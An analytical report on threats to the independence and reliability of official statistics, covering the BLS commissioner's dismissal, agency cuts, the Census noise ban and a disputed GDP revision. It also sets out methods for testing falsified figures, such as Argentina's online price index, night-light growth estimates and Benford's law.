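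William Wiatrowski, the deputy commissioner and a longtime BLS official, became acting commissioner on the day of the dismissal and still held the post at the end of January 2026. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, chief economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while BLS reassessed its methods. The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 (Axios, *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency*, 2026). According to Smith's *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*, it had sensed that Antoni lacked the votes for confirmation.

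Trump's second choice, Brett Matsumoto, had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on leave from BLS to work at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, in a single vote that covered dozens of other nominees. The narrow margin is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He took office on 11 August.

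At his confirmation hearing in June, Matsumoto said he did not believe that BLS data had been fabricated or rigged, according to Reuters. His answer carries some weight because he was contradicting the president who nominated him, and because he had worked at the bureau, although on prices and not on the jobs figures.

No official inquiry has reported an altered figure. For its June 2026 audit, GAO closely examined the quality of both surveys but did not search for tampering. All 14 outside experts and institutions it interviewed agreed that the jobs report used accepted statistical practices, and 12 considered the report accurate enough for their purposes. In January 2026, five months after the dismissal, GAO asked them again. Nine replied, and none had substantively changed their view. The 14 were not a representative sample, though they included the Federal Reserve, Goldman Sachs and the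 US Chamber of Commerce.

The Labor Department's inspector general opened a review of BLS's data collection and revisions in September 2025 (Buchwald, *Dept. of Labor launches investigation into data collection process at BLS*, 2025). In June 2026, the same office published a separate audit of three incidents in 2024 in which BLS released data too early or improperly. In one of them, in May 2024, BLS released consumer price data ahead of time (Labor Department Office of Inspector General, *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk*, 2026). Early releases are a failure because they can give some traders an advantage, but they do not make the figures less accurate.

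After the dismissal, the American Statistical Association (2025) warned that the United States was going the same way as Greece and Argentina. The comparison with Argentina does not yet hold for BLS. Argentina's government put its own people in charge of calculating the figures, while career staff at BLS have kept control of that work, first under the deputy commissioner and then under an economist from the bureau's research division.

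### Underfunding and the quality of the jobs data

BLS's budget had been shrinking for years before Trump returned to office. By August 2025 it was about 20 percent below its 2010 level, adjusted for inflation, and the administration was proposing a further 8 percent cut. Congress resisted the deepest cuts. In a remark quoted by a Bloomberg columnist in Mint (2026), McEntarfer linked the budget cuts to response rates. She said people and businesses have become harder to reach, so each reply costs more to get, while the cuts have fallen hardest on the field staff who collect replies.

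An estimate's margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of replies, so if the sample stays the same, a fall in the household response rate from 87 to 69 percent widens the margin by about 12 percent. In April 2025 BLS relaxed its standard for the unemployment rate, requiring the survey to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points rather than 0.2. BLS also cut its target for monthly estimates in the employer survey from 25,450 in fiscal 2020 to 22,900 in fiscal 2025, and it no longer reports some detailed figures, such as employment in breakfast cereal manufacturing.

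A worse problem would be non-response bias, which arises when those who reply differ from those who don't. The studies GAO reviewed found little such bias in the unemployment rate, but they did not cover the years after 2021.

More money would probably not restore the response rates of 2015. They fell sharply in the pandemic and never recovered, and other surveys have had the same problem. BLS officials told GAO that employers respond no more often in states that legally require them to, perhaps because those states do not enforce the rule. Underfunding also does not explain all the recent surprises in the monthly figures. Economists' forecasts missed by an average of 88,000 jobs in 2026, compared with about 50,000 in the 2010s, but BLS had also introduced a new model of business openings and closures, which is more volatile and harder to forecast.

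Dismissing the commissioner addressed none of these problems, and other decisions made some harder to fix. In February 2025 the administration abolished three committees of outside experts and data users, one of which had been advising BLS on the online reply option. In January 2026 about a third of the bureau's leadership posts were vacant. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist who heads the Economic Policy Institute, argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling. She said the president's rhetoric and the withholding of resources might do more lasting damage.

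### The education statistics centre

The National Center for Education Statistics lost staff much faster than BLS. It had 104 employees in January 2025 and 12 a year later, according to Higher Ed Dive's summary of a GAO report dated 1 December 2026. Its parent body, the Institute of Education Sciences, shrank from 192 to 22. Most of the departures followed mass layoffs in March 2025, months before the president dismissed McEntarfer. The Education Department also cancelled 108 of the institute's contracts, worth about $791 million.

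One of those contracts supported the *Condition of Education*, a compendium of statistics that Congress requires by 1 June each year. *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition came out in May 2026, eleven months late and shorter than usual. The 2026 edition was on time. The delay had the same effect as suppression, since readers went without the figures for most of a year, but nothing suggests that anyone held the report back because of its contents.

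The department seems to have had little idea of which staff it needed. In February 2025 its officials had listed 166 employees whose jobs included duties required by law. In a 2025 lawsuit over the layoffs, the government produced only one document from the time to explain them, a one-page organisation chart with names highlighted in red. The judge called this record "quite literally a paper-thin one" but ruled that she had no authority to reverse the cuts. The institute later rehired seven of the people it had laid off, after paying them a combined $300,000 in severance.

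The department's press secretary, Savannah Newhouse, replied that hiring specialists was "a sign of disciplined, agile management" and that GAO had ignored the institute's successes. Officials told GAO that cancelling contracts had let them reassess and redesign the work, but by September 2026 they could not produce any analysis of what to do about the cancelled contracts.

### Homeland Security's missing reports

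Statisticians at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) kept producing figures for officials, but the department released far fewer to the public. Marc Rosenblum ran its statistics office until he resigned in July 2026. He told Malleck in an interview, *The Statistician in Charge of Immigration Data Under Trump Quit This Summer*, that the office stopped publishing its monthly immigration enforcement report in January 2025 and had not resumed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not released its annual report for fiscal 2025, although fiscal 2027 had begun. Some of the missing reports are required by law.

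Rosenblum said that public reporting did not count as a priority under the president's executive orders, and that DHS had reduced his role in keeping figures consistent across its agencies. He resigned partly because the administration's immigration agenda was far outside his values. This is some reason to be cautious about his view of the administration's motives, but outsiders can check that the reports have stopped. The interview includes no reply from DHS.

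He considered reports from the statistical offices of DHS and its agencies generally reliable, and he did not accuse his former colleagues of falsifying anything. But he would not assume that figures in press releases from the secretary or the White House were correct. The halt covers the whole monthly report, but political staff can still choose which figures to release to the public through press releases.

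### The Census Bureau

#### The ban on statistical noise

The clearest case of political direction over statistical methods is an order the commerce secretary signed on 4 June 2026. It restricts how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) may keep people and firms from being identified in published figures. The Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) states that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product". Noise infusion means adding small random changes to data. The agencies must instead publish less detail (coarsening) or, as a last resort, withhold the figure.

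Suppose a village of 40 people has three veterans. If the bureau adds noise to the count, it might publish five. If it coarsens the count instead, it might publish "fewer than ten" or merge the village with its neighbours. The noisy figure is wrong, but such errors tend to cancel when a planner adds up the figures for many villages. The planner may not be able to do much with the coarsened figure, even though it is true.

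Differential privacy, which the bureau used for the 2020 census, is a way of adding noise with a mathematical guarantee. A method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it)

In differential privacy, a small ε means the published tables would have been almost equally likely with or without any one person's data, so they reveal little about that person. A smaller ε requires more noise. The order bans differential privacy and also covers older techniques, such as swapping records between places, which the bureau had used for decades.

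The department's argument has some merit, because noise makes counts for small places less accurate. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order as a response to concerns that noise had made the statistics less trustworthy, but acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. A Commerce spokeswoman blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence, but did not reply when asked for examples, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) objects that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and notes that even critics of the 2020 methods have deep concerns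 about the ban.

Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, traces the ban to a conspiracy theory that noise added people to Democratic states and so shifted political power. That cannot have happened in the 2020 count, because the bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress.

The order is political interference with professional independence, because a cabinet secretary took a choice of method away from the statisticians. Yet the order cites Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, under which agencies should make such choices themselves. The bureau says it gave technical guidance, so its staff had some part in the policy. Because the order is public and applies to every product, it is an unlikely tool for changing a particular result, and its main effect will be fewer published figures.

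#### Delays and departures

On 4 August the Census Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, told the commerce secretary that the delay was a direct result of the order. The bureau published the results at the end of October, six weeks later than usual. In November its calendar still listed no date for the next batch, normally published in December. The bureau does not expect the survey to comply fully with the order until 2029.

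Accounts differ on what data the public will lose. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that bureau leaders, at a statistics conference on 2 August, conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports from the same session that no data products are being discontinued. Both can be right, because a survey can continue even if many of its local tables are no longer published.

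Donna Daily, the longtime head of the American Community Survey, left on 13 November after 36 years at the bureau. Some people who spoke anonymously to Talking Points Memo said she had clashed with political appointees over the order, while others blamed more general tension. Most of them said she had been escorted from the building. The bureau did not comment, and the reason for her departure is not well attested.

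#### The noncitizen voting report

On 19 August, the Commerce Department removed its ban on political interference, a day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report with claims about voting by noncitizens. According to NPR, the report came from a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under Biden, said that career experts had not been included and called the publication an example of "inappropriate influence". Neither the department nor the bureau answered NPR's questions.

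This report is a more worrying sign than anything known to have happened at BLS. If Santos is right, political staff published findings under the bureau's name without involving the people who normally check them. Groshen drew a similar contrast in her interview with Talking Points Memo, saying that her confidence in career statisticians had grown but that at the Census Bureau she worried that "the political people are overruling them".

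### The GDP revision of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, BEA estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter. On 25 November it raised the estimate to 4.3 percent. Trump at first celebrated the higher figure. According to Boston 25 News' *Trump calls GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation of Commerce Department*, the next day he called the earlier figure fake and the difference a "massive, and purposeful, error". He linked it to his party's loss of both houses of Congress and demanded an investigation.

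BEA had put both dates on its release calendar in advance, and its third estimate is due on 23 December. It attributed the increase to updated data on software prices and retail sales, which showed more business investment and consumer spending than it had first estimated. The change of 0.9 percentage points was larger than the average since 1996, which is 0.5 according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Accuses His Own Administration of Releasing 'Fake' Economic Figures*. BEA made a larger change during Trump's first term, when it raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2020 by 1.2 points, so Trump's claim that this one was a record is false.

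Annual rates also make the revision look bigger than it is, because they show how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. BEA's estimate of growth within the quarter rose from about 0.84 percent to about 1.06 percent, so the first estimate had missed roughly 0.2 percent of output. That estimate was hardly damaging to the government, since it already showed growth speeding up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter.

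Trump based his August 2025 accusation on a revision that lowered earlier figures, and his November 2026 accusation on one that raised them. Any agency that corrects its first estimates will eventually raise or lower them close to an election.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BEA, welcomed the higher figure as evidence of economic strength. The president made his charge on Thanksgiving Day, when most government offices were closed, and neither the department nor BEA immediately answered questions about it. Inquisitr's *Trump demands probe after GDP revised from 3.4% to 4.3%* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had opened the investigation he demanded.

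## Independent measurements: testing whether official figures were false

Outsiders can test whether official figures were falsified if they can measure the same thing, or something closely tied to it, without the government's help. Supermarket prices provided convincing evidence about Argentina's inflation. Similar attempts have given less certain results for Turkish inflation and for economic growth under authoritarian governments. Tests based only on the digits of published numbers are weaker still.

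### Argentina's online price index

In March 2008, a year after the government replaced the head of Argentina's price index, the economist Alberto Cavallo started Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), a website that published daily inflation figures calculated from supermarkets' online prices. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested how reliable such figures were by comparing online and official inflation in five Latin American countries. From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo's software visited supermarket websites every day and recorded the price of each product for sale.

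The calculation has three steps. For each category of goods, such as milk, Cavallo divided every product's price today by its price yesterday and took the geometric average of the ratios. With n products, that means multiplying the n ratios together and taking the nth root:

R(j,t) = [(p₁,ₜ / p₁,ₜ₋₁) × … × (pₙ,ₜ / pₙ,ₜ₋₁)]^(1/n)

where j is the category, t is the day and p is a price. If one of three brands of milk goes up by 2 percent and the others stay the same, R is 1.0066, a rise of 0.66 percent. He then multiplied the daily averages together to get an index for the category:

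I(j,t) = R(j,1) × R(j,2) × … × R(j,t)

Finally he averaged the categories, giving each one the weight it has in the official consumer price index:

S(t) = Σ (wⱼ / W) × I(j,t)

where wⱼ is the category's official weight and W is the total weight of all the categories in the sample. For comparison he averaged the official price indices for food, drinks and household products, so that both sides covered the same kinds of goods.

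| Country | Online inflation, annual average (%) | Official inflation, same goods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Brazil | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Chile | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Venezuela | 27.4 | 29.4 |

*Source: Cavallo. The Venezuelan online index has no category weights, because the supermarket's data could not support them.*

In four countries, the online and official inflation rates differed by two percentage points or less, and in three of those the online rate was lower. In Argentina, the online rate was almost 12 points higher. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose by 35 percent. The close match in Venezuela rules out the possibility that the method fails whenever inflation is high.

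Prices at one supermarket in Buenos Aires might still not have represented what Argentines paid. Cavallo and Rigobon write in *Billion Prices Project* that they look for large chains that sell both online and in shops, because online-only retailers account for few purchases. The main Argentine retailer was the country's largest supermarket chain, with 28 percent of the market. Cavallo also built an index from a small online-only shop with richer customers, which also rose much faster than the official index.

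Price controls could not explain the gap either. The supermarket's website marked products under a government price agreement, so Cavallo could follow the 597 products that were controlled at some point. Their prices jumped when the controls ended, and over the whole period they rose about as fast as other prices. He also priced the 45 foods in the official basket for measuring extreme poverty and found that their cost had risen 91 percent by March 2011, compared with 31 percent in the official figures. Even an index of the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow group, chosen in hindsight, often showed annual inflation twice as high as the official rate.

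The official figures followed the real ups and downs of prices. Month to month, the correlation between online and official inflation was higher in Argentina (0.60) than in any of the other four countries. Prices from an unrepresentative supermarket would probably have matched the official index worst on these short-term movements. Cavallo found that he could closely reproduce the official index by using one third of the daily inflation he observed. He suggests that officials changed the total at the end of the process, when only a handful of people see it, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. That is plausible but unproven, since shrinking every category by the same proportion would give much the same result.

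The falsified index also distorted other statistics. Cavallo used online prices for the food basket to estimate that 6.7 percent of the population lived in extreme poverty in early 2011. The official figure was 2.5 percent. He also roughly recalculated annual economic growth to March 2011 as 0.5 percent, compared with an official rate of about 10 percent.

However, his method uses the official weights, so it can detect false prices but not bad weights. It would have provided no evidence about the dispute of February 2026, which concerned INDEC's use of spending weights from 2004. It also leaves out rents and most services, and the goods in the Argentine sample made up 49 percent of the official consumer basket.

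Other researchers could build similar indexes. Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues (2019) built IPC Online, another online index, to let people cross-check prices in different places, and describe it in *Measuring inflation in Argentina*. Cavallo's site stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018, according to Inflación Verdadera, two years after a new government had disowned the old figures.

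### How a monthly understatement compounds

Cavallo estimated that Argentina's official index missed an average of 0.84 percentage points of inflation a month. Suppose prices really rise by 1.5 percent a month and the government publishes 0.66 percent. After 48 months,

true price level = 1.015⁴⁸ = 2.04

published price level = 1.0066⁴⁸ = 1.37

Prices have risen by 104 percent, but the official index shows a rise of 37 percent. A pension of 1,000 pesos that follows the official index has grown to 1,371 pesos, while the goods it used to buy now cost 2,043 pesos, so it has lost a third of its purchasing power.

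Compounding also makes the falsification easier to detect. A gap of 0.84 points in a single month would prove very little, because Argentina's monthly online rate had a standard deviation of 1.11 points and a single shop's prices can change for reasons specific to that shop. The Colombian supermarket, for example, held a storewide sale every quarter that lowered the online index for about a week. Such errors mostly reverse, but a steady understatement accumulates until no sale or delivery problem could explain it.

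It also makes the falsification hard to abandon. After four years, the government in this example would have to publish a one-off jump of 49 percent to bring its index back to the true level. It could avoid the jump by publishing accurate monthly rates from then on, but the index would stay a third too low. Cavallo suspects that Argentina's government set out to hide what it thought was a temporary rise in inflation, then found it increasingly hard to admit the lie.

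### Turkey's Inflation Research Group

The Inflation Research Group (ENAG), a group of academics, still publishes its own inflation rate every month, although Turkey's statistics office, TurkStat, filed a criminal complaint against them in 2021. ENAG reported annual inflation of 44.57 percent for November 2026, according to Korkusuz's *ENAG kasım ayı enflasyonunu açıkladı!* (2026). TurkStat's official rate was 30.08 percent, according to Bianet's *Turkey’s inflation stands at 30% in November as essential expenses rise faster* (2026).

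| Annual inflation to | ENAG (%) | TurkStat (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 56.8 | 31.1 | 26 |
| October 2026 | 45.1 | 29.8 | 15 |
| November 2026 | 44.6 | 30.1 | 14 |

*Sources: BSS/AFP (2025) for November 2025, Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's inflation edges back above 30%, but underlying trend eases* (2026) for the official October rate, Korkusuz and Bianet for the rest.*

The gap has narrowed by almost half in a year, almost entirely because ENAG's figure fell. TurkStat also changed its base year, basket and source of weights in January 2026 (Trading Economics, *Turkey Inflation Rate at 4-Year Low*, 2026), so official rates from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. The two series do not always move together. Between October and November 2026, the official annual rate rose slightly while ENAG's fell.

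Critics object that ENAG has not disclosed enough of its method for anyone to reproduce the index. ENAG replies that it collects prices automatically online and combines them in the standard way, but an outsider would need the list of products, their prices and the weights to check the result. The same objection applies to TurkStat, which stopped publishing the average prices of individual goods in 2022.

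No sensible reweighting of TurkStat's main spending groups for November 2026 could produce ENAG's overall inflation rate of 44.57 percent, although giving housing and education more weight would raise the official figure. Only education, at 48.43 percent, rose faster than ENAG's overall rate, and health was next at 42.46 percent. The two indices must therefore differ on price rises within the groups. That difference could still have an innocent cause. For instance, an index built from online listings would pick up the rents that new tenants pay, while sitting tenants may pay much less.

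Price levels offer a better test than annual rates. If ENAG is right about both years, prices rose by about 127 percent between November 2024 and November 2026, while TurkStat's rates imply about 71 percent. The same basket would then cost about a third more than the official index implies. That difference is large enough to detect with old receipts or archived web pages for a few hundred identical products. Until someone publishes such a comparison, ENAG's figures are a good reason to examine TurkStat's index but do not establish that it is false.

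### Night lights and economic growth

Growth figures are harder to check than inflation because outsiders can collect prices from shops but can't observe GDP directly. Economists have instead used satellite images of lights at night, on the reasoning that people use more light as they produce and consume more. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) developed the method to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts. It found that the best estimate for those countries gives roughly equal weight to official growth figures and growth predicted from lights.

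The economist Luis Martinez turned the method into a test for exaggeration. In an early version of his study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), he asks whether the same growth in light goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. The main regression is

ln(GDP) = β ln(lights) + γA + δ[A × ln(lights)] + country effect + year effect + error

where A measures how autocratic a country is in a given year. The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as a climate or culture that leads people to use more light, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. β is the elasticity in a country where A is zero: the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 percent change in light. In an autocracy the elasticity is β + δA. If governments everywhere reported honestly, and light followed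 output in the same way everywhere, δ would be zero.

An early version of Martinez's study, which covered 179 countries from 1992 to 2008, estimated that the most autocratic governments inflated annual growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. The published version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022), put the overstatement in autocracies at about 35 percent, so an autocracy that truly grew by 2 percent would report 2.7 percent. That version used 184 countries and data up to 2013, according to a summary of the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The change between versions suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and the specification, though both versions found that autocracies overstate growth.

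#### Whether light means the same thing in autocracies

The regression cannot distinguish a government that exaggerates from an economy whose output grows faster than its lighting for some other reason. If autocracies invest more in mines and heavy industry, which may add a lot to GDP without adding much light, δ would be positive even if every figure were true. The country effects do not solve this problem, because they remove only constant differences between countries, not differences in how light responds to growth.

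Martinez tested many such explanations, and the result remained after he allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the capacity of statistical offices. His more persuasive evidence is where and when the extra growth appeared. It was larger in the year before elections and in years of weak growth. Among low-income countries that had been eligible for World Bank aid, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify, and so no longer had a reason to look poor. It also appeared in investment and government spending, where the figures rely heavily on the government's own records, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be partly checked against household surveys or trading partners' records.

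Differences in lighting technology would not obviously vary with elections or aid rules. But some of these patterns could have other explanations. Governments may actually build more before an election, and investment may generate less light than consumption does. Martinez also found no excess in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter data standard. Signing up might discourage exaggeration, but governments with honest statistics may also be more willing to sign up.

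Later work on the lights data gives more reason for caution. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) derives how the measured relation between light and output depends on measurement error, the size of the areas studied and how unevenly activity is spread within them. In Indonesia, the elasticity rose towards one when the analysis moved from districts to provinces, although the economy was the same. This undermines the assumption that one elasticity should hold everywhere, though the paper does not test Martinez's result. *Lost in Translation* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) examines errors in the older satellite data on which Martinez mainly relied. In one example, a regression of children's weight on light, the estimate from the older data was 1.5 times as large as the estimate from newer data. Such errors would bias Martinez's comparison only if they differed between autocracies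 and democracies, which is possible.

Magee and Doces had earlier used night-time lights to argue that authoritarian governments overstate growth (*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, 2015). The agreement between the two studies is some reassurance, but both use lights as a proxy for growth, so any fault in that proxy would affect both.

The estimate is also an average, so it cannot show that a particular government falsified its figures. An autocracy's figures would get the same downward correction whether or not its statisticians reported honestly. Martinez adjusts China's GDP increase between 1992 and 2008 from more than threefold to slightly less than 2.5-fold. Among other economists who have studied China directly, some find exaggeration and others find none, or even understatement.

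### Digit tests

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many large collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives 30.1 percent for 1 and only 4.6 percent for 9. The reason is easiest to see in something that grows at a steady rate. It has to double to get from 100 to 200, but needs to grow by only 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far longer on numbers that start with 1. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

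To apply the test, an investigator counts the first digits in a set of official figures and compares the counts with those the law predicts. The usual measure is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the nine digits. If the law holds for honest data of that kind, a total above 15.5 would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

Genuine data often do not follow Benford's law. It works best for numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns. A price index that starts at 100 and stays below 200 always begins with 1, and unemployment rates rarely leave a narrow range. There may also be too few numbers for a reliable test. Four years of monthly inflation rates give 48 figures, and only about two of them should begin with 9 under the law.

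The test can also miss fraud. Numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it after they are all multiplied by the same amount. A government that published one third of true inflation every month, as Argentina's roughly did, could pass the test.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. In 2011 a team led by the economist Bernhard Rauch found that Greece's economic data departed further from Benford's law than those of any other euro country. However, Greece's misreporting was already public, and Belgium, which had no comparable scandal, came close behind. Martinez cites work showing that balance-of-payments data in general fail the test. Rounding, estimation and changes of definition can all alter the digits. The result also does not show which figure is wrong, in which direction or by how much. Digit tests are therefore best used to choose which accounts to audit.

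### What an outside check needs

An outside check needs an observable proxy that moves with the official figure and that the government cannot easily control. Cavallo's software could collect prices from abroad, and governments cannot edit satellite images. Many official figures have no such proxy. Unemployment cannot be counted from a website, and outsiders cannot test an AI model if its developer doesn't give them access. Even a good proxy can become unusable if shops take down their prices or a statistics office stops releasing the details needed for comparison.

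The people who do the measuring must also be free to publish. Cavallo worked at American universities, out of reach of the officials who fined economists in Buenos Aires. He reports that most of the independent economists the government threatened had to stop publishing their estimates. Seven provinces, which depended on tax money from the national government, also announced that they would stop publishing theirs. If Cavallo had needed a local office and staff to visit shops, the government might have silenced him too. So a shortage of rival figures is poor evidence that the official ones are accurate.

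A gap between two measures means little without a comparison group, because any two methods will give somewhat different results. Cavallo measured the gap in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where he had no particular reason to suspect the official index. Martinez used democracies as his comparison group, so his estimate measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do. ENAG could run its method on prices in a country with a trusted index. If its figure there were also 14 points above the official one, its method would probably be the cause of the gap.

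## Event studies, experiments and market prices: what distrust does

People who doubt official figures may postpone investments, demand higher interest or look for numbers elsewhere. Economists have studied these reactions closely in Argentina, where the inflation figures were false, and in the United States, where nobody has shown that the jobs figures were false. Many Argentines realized the official figures were wrong and corrected for them. In the US, the best-known estimate is that dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics cost about $20 billion, but several steps in the calculation are weak.

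### The $20 billion estimate

The estimate comes from an event study in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). An event study compares a measure shortly before and after a sudden event. This one compared the daily Economic Policy Uncertainty Index before and after Erika McEntarfer's dismissal on 1 August 2025. The index tracks the share of US newspaper articles that contain terms related to uncertainty about economic policy.

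The index averaged 251.2 from 25 to 31 July and 378.0 from 1 to 7 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50 percent. Comparing full weeks cancels out differences in how much newspapers publish on each weekday. The rise was the fifth largest of 482 such changes around jobs reports since 1985.

Other news contributed to the rise. BLS had cut its earlier jobs estimates by 258,000 that morning, and Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation in the afternoon. To allow for the revision, the economists used earlier jobs reports to estimate how the index usually responds to revisions of different sizes:

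change in ln(index) = −0.25 + 0.023 × ln(size of revision)

For a revision of 258,000 jobs, the formula predicts only a small rise. Subtracting it left 118.4 points.

To separate the dismissal from other causes of uncertainty, they searched Google News for articles from the first week of August and found 253 that mentioned "uncertainty". Of these, 47 (18.6 percent) also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so they attributed the same share of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal.

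The last step converts index points into lost output. A 2016 study by Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who created the index, had estimated that industrial production falls by 1.1 percent after a 90-point rise in the monthly index. Bloom and colleagues scaled this down for a smaller rise that lasted a week instead of a month:

1.1% × (22.0 / 90) × (12 / 52) × $31,098 billion = $19.3 billion

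The final term on the left is a year's US GDP. The same method gives a loss of about 31,000 jobs. BLS's fiscal 2025 budget was $704 million, so the estimated GDP loss is about 27 times that. The paper rounds this to $25 lost for every $1 of budget.

### Weak steps in the estimate

The result depends heavily on how much of the rise in the index one attributes to the dismissal.

| Share of the rise attributed to the dismissal | Index points | Lost GDP ($ billion) |
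|---|---|---|
| All of it, after allowing for the revision | 118.4 | 103.9 |
| McEntarfer's share of articles naming her or Kugler | 83.4 | 73.2 |
| BLS and McEntarfer's share of articles on uncertainty | 22.0 | 19.3 |

*Source: Bloom and colleagues.*

The economists prefer the lowest figure and call it conservative. It rests on 47 articles, so each one adds about $400 million to the estimated loss. Some of the articles may have been about the weak jobs report, which any reporter would attribute to BLS. The earlier adjustment does not fully remove this problem, because it accounts for the size of a revision but not its direction.

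Tariffs are another difficulty, because Trump set new rates for dozens of countries on the evening of 31 July and much of the coverage therefore fell in the second week. The economists chose short windows to avoid trade news from earlier in July and a controversy at the Federal Reserve later in August. They rely on the article count to remove tariff news within the windows, but an article about uncertainty that discussed both tariffs and BLS would still count towards the dismissal.

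The index also measures newspaper coverage, so a front-page story about politicised data can raise it even if no company changes its plans. And the calculation applies a response estimated for industrial production to the whole of GDP, which is mostly services. Industrial production usually swings more than services do, so this probably overstates the loss.

The estimate could also be too low. Newspapers stop covering a story within days, but businesses may keep worrying about the data. If the 22-point rise had represented a full month of uncertainty, the same method would give a loss of $84 billion. Bloom and colleagues add that firms may abandon some research or training projects instead of delaying them.

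The ratio of $25 to $1 compares the cost of one event, the dismissal, with one year of the BLS budget. It does not show that another dollar for BLS would produce $25 of output, because the dismissal took no money from the agency. The paper makes a reasonable case that damaging trust in an agency could cost more than running it. But it gives no margin of error for its $20 billion estimate, and the true cost of this dismissal could be far from that, even close to zero.

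### How Argentines corrected official inflation

Argentina offers better evidence about belief, because researchers randomly varied what people were told. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports an experiment added to an online opinion survey, with a final sample of 3,138 people, in December 2012, almost six years into the falsification of the price index. A control group received no information. Everyone else read one sentence that gave an annual inflation rate of 10, 20 or 30 percent and attributed it to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All respondents then estimated inflation over the past 12 months and predicted it for the next 12.

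The researchers found a real source for every message. For the official messages, they used the official consumer price index, which showed inflation of about 10 percent. They also used the GDP deflator, a broader price measure, which showed about 20 percent, and wage growth, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation and which was about 30 percent.

| Inflation rate in the message (%) | Average belief if the source was official (%) | Average belief if the source was unofficial (%) |
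|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| 30 | 42.1 | 34.8 |

*Source: Cavallo and colleagues. The control group's average was 28.3 percent.*

People reacted to an official figure of 10 percent almost exactly as they did to an unofficial figure of 20 percent, and to an official 20 percent much as they did to an unofficial 30 percent. They seem to have added about 10 percentage points to official figures, which was roughly the true gap at the time.

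The researchers had predicted this from a model of a rational learner who knows that the official source is biased. Such a person combines three pieces of information:

new belief = (1 − v − w) × old belief + v × unofficial rate + w × (official rate − believed bias)

Here v and w are weights that grow with the perceived precision of each source. Someone who believes the bias is −10 points treats an official rate of 10 percent as 20 percent. The official number still carries information, so a rational person corrects it instead of ignoring it.

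Ricardo Reis, one of two economists who raised objections in comments on the study, noted that people's answers often drift towards any number an interviewer mentions, and that the data could fit other kinds of correction, such as multiplying the official rate. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Cavallo and colleagues found that only about half of the reaction was genuine. But drift towards the number cannot explain why people who read that official inflation was 30 percent answered 42 percent on average.

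Stefan Nagel objected that most respondents probably took every official figure for the consumer price index, so the official messages of 20 and 30 percent may have misled them. The official 10 percent message avoids this problem because it did reflect the index, the government's headline number. People who read it ended up with almost the same average belief about inflation as the control group, so it did not noticeably lower perceived inflation in this sample.

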